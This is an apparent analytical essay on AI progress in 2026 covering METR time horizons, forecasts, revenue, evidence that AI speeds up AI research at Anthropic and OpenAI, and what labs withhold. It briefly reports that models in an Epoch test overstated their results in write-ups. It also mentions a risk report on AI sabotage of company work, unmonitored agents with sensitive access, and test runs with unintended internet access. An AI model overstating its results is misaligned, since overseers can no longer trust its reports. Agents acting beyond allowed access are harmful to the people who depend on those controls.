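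The doubling time has therefore roughly halved, but most of that change seems to have happened well before 2026. On the original tasks, METR's doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024, which is about the same as the current 3.6 months (110 days). The January 2026 tasks gave a shorter figure of 89 days for models since 2024. Todd notes that Epoch AI also found its capability index rising faster from early 2024. Public time horizons therefore give little support for a sharp acceleration in the summer of 2026, though Amodei can also see models that outsiders can't.

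A cruder calculation gives a slightly slower rate. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check, because the first and last measurements used different tasks.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people probably affect the time horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.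 The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

Some of the errors also work in opposite directions. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many experts fail. But the people METR hires are new to each project, so its times, and therefore the horizons, are probably too long.

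### Where the trend would lead

A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings. The table shows how long this increase and two larger ones would take at three rates, counting from 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | One every 3.6 months | One every 4.5 months | One every 7 months |
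|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 12 months (November 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 28 months (March 2029) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (late 2029) | 43 months (mid-2030) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

Each extra month in the doubling time delays the work-year horizon by about six months, so forecasters who rely on the trend have to move their dates when they revise their estimate of the doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Together with some other changes, this brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

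The starting point matters less. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date in the 3.6-month column would be only about four months later. Requiring more reliable work makes a bigger difference. If Opus 4.6's 14-to-one ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model would need almost four more doublings to complete the same tasks 80% of the time, which would add nearly 14 months even at the fast rate.

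I would not treat any of these dates as a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold beyond the tasks METR has tested.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. Tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. The data they studied included no tasks longer than 30 hours, and beyond that length there could be another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

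Todd reports that many people expect growth to become faster than exponential, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied that a junior developer who becomes good at tasks lasting a few weeks is still not ready to guide a huge project for years. This is a good reason not to expect long-range ability to come automatically, but junior developers do become senior ones with practice, and AI may gain that ability the same way.

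A year-long task, in METR's sense, is also one where each step depends on what the earlier steps revealed. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. AI could therefore take over a large amount of work in short pieces long before it had a horizon of a year.

### Freelance work, prices and mathematics

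The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

That is a 16-fold rise in just over a year, and it is harder to dismiss than a rise on a coding test because the models are measured against work that a client paid for. But about half of the rise comes from Fable 5.2 alone, and it still fell short of the professional on most projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The score also can't keep multiplying, because its maximum is 100%.

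Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that is far steeper than the average. Cheaper models let a company run many more copies, or make many more attempts at the same problem, for the same money, though they don't raise the limit of what AI can do.

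The most striking results of 2026 came from mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), but Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed the higher figure. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open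 problems in mathematics, appeared the same month and was also found with AI.

Experts had worked on some of these problems for decades, so the 27-hour horizon is not an upper limit on what AI can do. But the model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. A single horizon averages over very uneven abilities, and AI is unusually strong in mathematics.

### Work that is harder to check

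A computer can often check the answer to a math problem, as it can with METR's software tasks. This helps companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so it works best when a program can score the attempts quickly and correctly. Hacking tests have the same advantage, since a break-in either works or doesn't. Training a model to propose new research projects is harder, because nobody has an easy way to score a thousand ideas.

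Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, but there was too little early data to be confident in that result.

Some of METR's November tasks called for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the models are getting better at this kind of work, though from a lower level.

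Epoch AI ran a more direct test of research ability in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because they already knew of the human method. This was only one research problem, and a difficult one. Still, to replace researchers, an AI must be able to invent new methods, and a long time horizon on software tasks evidently does not guarantee that.

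AI systems are also tested on companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without help, complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference, the running of finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

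In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is much larger. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to work out the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, and his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He compares these with a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The 26.7 hours are an estimate based on scores on Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement, and are much higher than METR's results suggest. METR's 27 hours are for 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still the same as for Opus 4.6, the 80% figure is about two hours. That is roughly ten times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is similar to the gap at 50%.

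A constant tenfold gap would delay the dates in the table by about a year at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, AI performance on real work would fall further behind the table. But four months is a short period, and the data leave out Anthropic, where METR assessed the pace of research but could not publish most of its evidence.

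### The effect on business

Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, but its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

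So far, the improvement is less visible in the business results of AI companies' customers. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That share would miss a growing benefit at companies that had already reported one. Even so, a technology that could do half of all 27-hour tasks in an ordinary office would probably have affected profit at more companies.

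One reason it hasn't may be the time it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes three. If the AI succeeds half the time, the employee spends three hours checking and an average of five redoing failed work, so the AI saves only two hours. At an 80% success rate, it saves five. Companies may therefore see little benefit while the 50% horizon rises, and then a lot within a short time once the models become reliable enough.

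## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most forecasts of extremely capable AI within a few years assume that AI will speed up its own development. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the 2024 pace of research. If research stays at twice that pace, the milestone is three years away. If the pace has already doubled and keeps doubling every year, it is less than 20 months away. People who agree about today's models can therefore disagree by years about the date, depending on how much they expect AI to speed up AI research.

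Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They trace the belief that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the assumption that AI will automate AI research and set off a feedback loop.

Faster AI research creates a feedback loop only if it produces AI that speeds up research even more. Spreadsheets, for example, made accountants faster without creating a loop, because faster accounting did not lead to better spreadsheets.

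### The feedback argument

The most prominent recent version of the argument is a white paper of 28 September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. Several signatories hold senior posts in the industry, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

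Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The argument is that if this share keeps rising, AI will eventually do nearly all of the work, including deciding what to try next.

Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI today, and training a good researcher takes years. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle. The signatories estimate that once AI reaches the level of a top researcher, a leading company could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. An upgrade would also reach every copy at once, whereas each person has to learn new skills individually.

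Those AI researchers would then work on building better AI. Each improvement would make the copies more capable or cheaper to run, which would enlarge the workforce looking for the next improvement. The signatories call the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress would happen in months or less.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder. The white paper uses a number for this, r, the returns to research effort. In models of this kind, r is roughly how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and its research output rises in step with its efficiency. Each doubling of the total effort then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

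- If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long, so progress keeps getting faster.
- If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long, so the loop loses speed even though AI does all the work.

Dong (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an account in the Chinese financial press, reports central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. From these estimates, the signatories calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

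This calculation assumes that companies have already automated all the research and that historical returns continue. In the past, researchers usually got more computing power as their numbers grew. A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no more computing power could get returns well below the historical range.

### What could slow the loop down

The signatories consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they name: limited computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs.

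Computing power may be the tightest of these limits. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's computers would each get very little time on them. They would also need some of those computers to run on. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and making fewer mistakes.

One episode suggests that computing power already limits some of OpenAI's research. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of concern about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for the machines, so adding researchers without adding machines would have helped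 less. This evidence covers only one week and one type of training.

Tasks that are hard to automate would hold back even a company with unlimited computers. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the whole process could go at most 20 times as fast. For Anthropic's 26%, the same calculation gives 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since people also use AI in the remaining 74%, or smaller, since AI may be doing work nobody would have bothered with before.

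Long training runs limit the speed of the loop because each round requires a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws attention to this "generation time". In the simple model with an r of 1.5, each doubling is so much shorter than the one before that infinitely many fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. Real capabilities cannot become infinite, so the model must break down at some point. Ord shows that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. If each generation took at least three months, there could be no more than four a year, however clever the AI researchers were.

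That would still allow very fast progress. Each generation could bring a bigger improvement than the last, and Ord describes a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, so the shortest possible generation may be well under three months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI should make research measurably faster long before any explosion. The best evidence that it already has comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked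 to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the improvement was 1.3 or three times as fast.

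The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval makes the result look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and to assume how the difficulty of the test questions varies. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. An outsider using only the index could not rule out a very small acceleration.

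When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. An index's difficulty rating for each test depends on how the included models perform, so adding other companies' models can change Anthropic's scores too. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would mean that part of the measured acceleration wasn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so the lower figure may understate Anthropic's progress.

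The choice of starting period also matters. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later period look fast. But including the newest unreleased models made the change look more like a lasting one than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. METR thinks non-AI causes played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

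This 80% is a share of the increase in speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and the pace with AI's contribution alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates and for two other guesses about AI's share.

| Growth of the index compared with the earlier rate | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
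|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The figure of 1.7 is also rough because METR's 80% describes October 2026, while the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025. If AI contributed less at the start of that year, its average effect over the year was below 1.7.

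So far, AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Anthropic has therefore sped up without the full automation that the white paper's most dramatic calculation depends on.

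It is harder to know whether the acceleration will keep growing. One year of data is hardly enough to distinguish a process that doubled in speed in late 2025 and then stayed at that speed from the early part of a feedback loop, because both would produce much the same index scores. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed the details on bottlenecks from the public version.

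Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the result with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in a separate review of the company's August risk report, considered that plausible even for Anthropic's July models. But the estimates vary enough that the true speedup could be more or less than twofold.

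### What Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny lists the evidence that METR saw but could not describe in public: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that most speed up research would be valuable to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

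Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

Readers have some reasons to be cautious when they have to trust METR's judgment. METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. During the project, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety partway through the project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own measurements of this split, but METR did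 not verify the split.

Anthropic's interests could have biased the result in either direction. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever. Investors might welcome rapid progress, but the finding also made Anthropic look as if it was speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. The result was probably not what METR's team hoped for, and Mowshowitz says they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

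### OpenAI's research intern

There is no comparable outside assessment of OpenAI, but the company published its own account, *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026. In it, OpenAI reported reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for AI that completes clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company hopes to have the next step, an automated researcher, by March 2028.

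Under this definition, people still have to do some of the hardest work, which is choosing the problem, turning it into a well-defined task and guiding the system. OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what its agents write.

Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed only one in five of its three-day tasks could arguably qualify.

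OpenAI's most striking figure is that by mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by a member of its research organisation. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so that is about 25 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people had worked. But the figure only measures running time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that spends all night fixing an important bug.

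Use is also very uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A minority of very heavy users therefore probably accounts for much of the average of 3.1 agent-workdays, and the typical researcher's work may have changed less.

The results on finished tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Tasks that would take several days would presumably need more help. The white paper goes further than these results in describing OpenAI's systems as routinely completing tasks that would take staff days. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain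 outcome. If agents did worse on those, the published success rates are too high.

Some of OpenAI's evidence is hard to explain without a real gain. Researchers ask fewer technical questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions after attendance fell. Employees say that agents are very good at fixing the problems with research systems that used to hold up experiments. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, though the company had much more computing power by then.

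OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. It gives no overall estimate comparable to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, so its report doesn't show which company has sped up more.

### Feeling faster

Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are usually much higher than the measured gains. For example, in an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

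Someone who thinks a task took 20% less time when it took 19% more overestimates their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If someone who now reports working twice as fast made the same error, they would actually be working about 1.3 times as fast.

Models have improved a lot since that trial, so AI may no longer slow developers down. METR's February 2026 progress report describes a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. The real gains were probably larger, because developers held some tasks back from the experiment. People may also have become better at judging how much AI helps them, but METR has not shown this.

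In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the same period as the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The survey and the trial involved different people and addressed different questions, so their results could both be right, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the later estimates too. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

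The same problem affects surveys that companies use to show that AI is not yet very capable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

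METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research and development in key areas. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

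By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

An earlier claim that Claude Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive also met with doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who says "four times as productive" may mean only that some tasks now take a quarter of the time.

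### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Even if engineers really did write equally good code eight times as fast, research would not go eight times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them for coding. At eight times the speed, the coding takes 0.625 days and the rest still takes five, so the whole project takes 5.625 days:

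1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.78

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher gets less than 1.8 times as much done. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the researcher would only get twice as much done. With the same eightfold speed-up, the researcher would get about 1.4 times as much done if coding took up 30% of the time, and about 3.3 times as much if it took up 80%.

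Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's figure nevertheless implies a gain of more than twofold. In the ten-day example, each project still needs the same amount of code, so someone who codes eight times as fast writes only 1.78 times as much. Anthropic's engineers actually contributed eight times as much, so they must have started using more code in each piece of research, presumably because the extra code was worth something.

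A common economic formula shows how this can give a higher figure. If code and other work matter equally, and one can partly replace the other, output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. AI can easily write a long program where a short one would do, and Anthropic itself doubts that the amount of code reflects its value. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

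If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, progress could still be only about 1.7 times as fast, as METR estimates, because experiments also have to wait for computers. Even the Slack polls could be consistent with that estimate. If staff became 12 times as fast at 46% of the work that determines the pace of progress, and the rest took as long as before, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

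## What do the companies know that the public does not?

METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research only because the company showed it material that other outsiders cannot see. Every leading AI company has material like this. If published, some of it would help competitors or criminals, and some would mainly embarrass the company. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind a company is withholding.

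### What the companies hold back

Companies usually use a new model for their own research and software development before they sell it, a practice known as internal deployment. Some models stay internal for good. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two. According to Mowshowitz, Model 1 was broadly similar to models outsiders already knew about. Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and planned to keep it for internal use. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could have good reasons for this, such as having specialised Model 2 for its own tasks, considering it too dangerous to release, or worrying that it would speed up competitors.

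Training methods are probably the easiest secret to justify. A competitor who learned which changes to training had worked could copy them without paying for the experiments that failed.

Companies publish many test scores but keep some of their tests private. There is a good reason for this, since a model that has seen the questions during training has an unfair advantage. But readers can't check conclusions that depend on private tests. METR (2026), for example, accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report.

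Safety failures can also stay hidden from the public for a long time, sometimes because the company itself hasn't noticed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The public learned about the gap in August 2026, and for much of the time before that, Anthropic didn't know about it either. Anthropic also overlooked 141,006 test runs in which its models had unintended access to the open internet. Mowshowitz points out that it found them only after events at OpenAI prompted a search.

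Staff forecasts may be the most useful item on the list. A company partway through training a model can predict the model's scores from early results that no outside forecaster has. Anthropic showed METR forecasts like these and then removed the details from the public version. The forecasts would be much less sensitive once the model was released, and publishing them then would let outsiders see how accurate the company's predictions usually are.

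### How far ahead are the internal models?

Companies rarely publish the date their staff started using a model. METR had these dates for its assessment of Anthropic, but for most other models outsiders have to estimate them from scattered evidence.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Outside access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
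| o3 (OpenAI) | Test results announced in December 2024 | April 2025 | At least four months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use from late February 2026 | April 2026, selected partners only | About six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In use by 7 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least four weeks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Covered by a report on the period to 15 July 2026 | None planned | No release planned |

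For recent models, one to three months seems a reasonable guess for the gap between a company having a model and releasing it. This could easily be too low, because two of the gaps are minimum figures and a model that is never released has no gap to measure. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed somewhat from the version it had tested in December.

Because AI is improving faster, a release delay of the same length now leaves the public further behind than it used to. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is one month ahead can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long, and one that is three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. With a public horizon of 27 hours, internal horizons would be about 33 and 48 hours. A seven-month lead like GPT-4's would now mean about 104 hours.

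The lead also depends on the kind of work. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so Model 2 failed about a quarter less often. Mowshowitz suspects that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal use. That may be too strong, because Anthropic said only that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and a modest improvement would also fit that description.

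Companies can also get more out of the same model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x" more computing power than ordinary users do. The number is clearly rough, but a company that can run thousands of agents on a problem for a week will learn things about its model that subscribers won't.

### One report in two versions

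Outsiders know roughly how the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August differed. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for automated research at roughly a twofold speedup. News coverage repeated the reassurance. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

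METR read the private version as part of its work at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version gave a firmer answer. METR also used figures in the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

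Both versions could be honest. If the best estimate is 1.97, "not yet by a factor of 2" is slightly more likely to be true than false. But the wording conveys too much certainty. If the estimate has a typical error of about 20%, there is about a 47% chance that the true figure is above two. If the estimate is too high, as Anthropic suspected, and the best guess should be 1.8, the chance is still about 30%. Someone who read only the public sentence would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

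METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the private version did not conceal an emergency. The public did not learn how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold until METR's review revealed it on 5 November. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which was closer to the private version than to the public one.

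*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the public report for people who work in cybersecurity, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

An evaluator had also received a fuller version of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The copy METR (2026) reviewed included five passages that the public version did not.

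### Reports and evaluators

Most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and risks. They can be very informative. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment came out. But the company decides what goes in, and a system card usually accompanies a release, so a model like Model 2 may never get one.

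Anthropic's risk reports fill part of that gap because they cover internal models too. In the August report, Anthropic also admitted to several embarrassing mistakes, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, became more positive about them on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to ask for an outside review of the report but had not done so.

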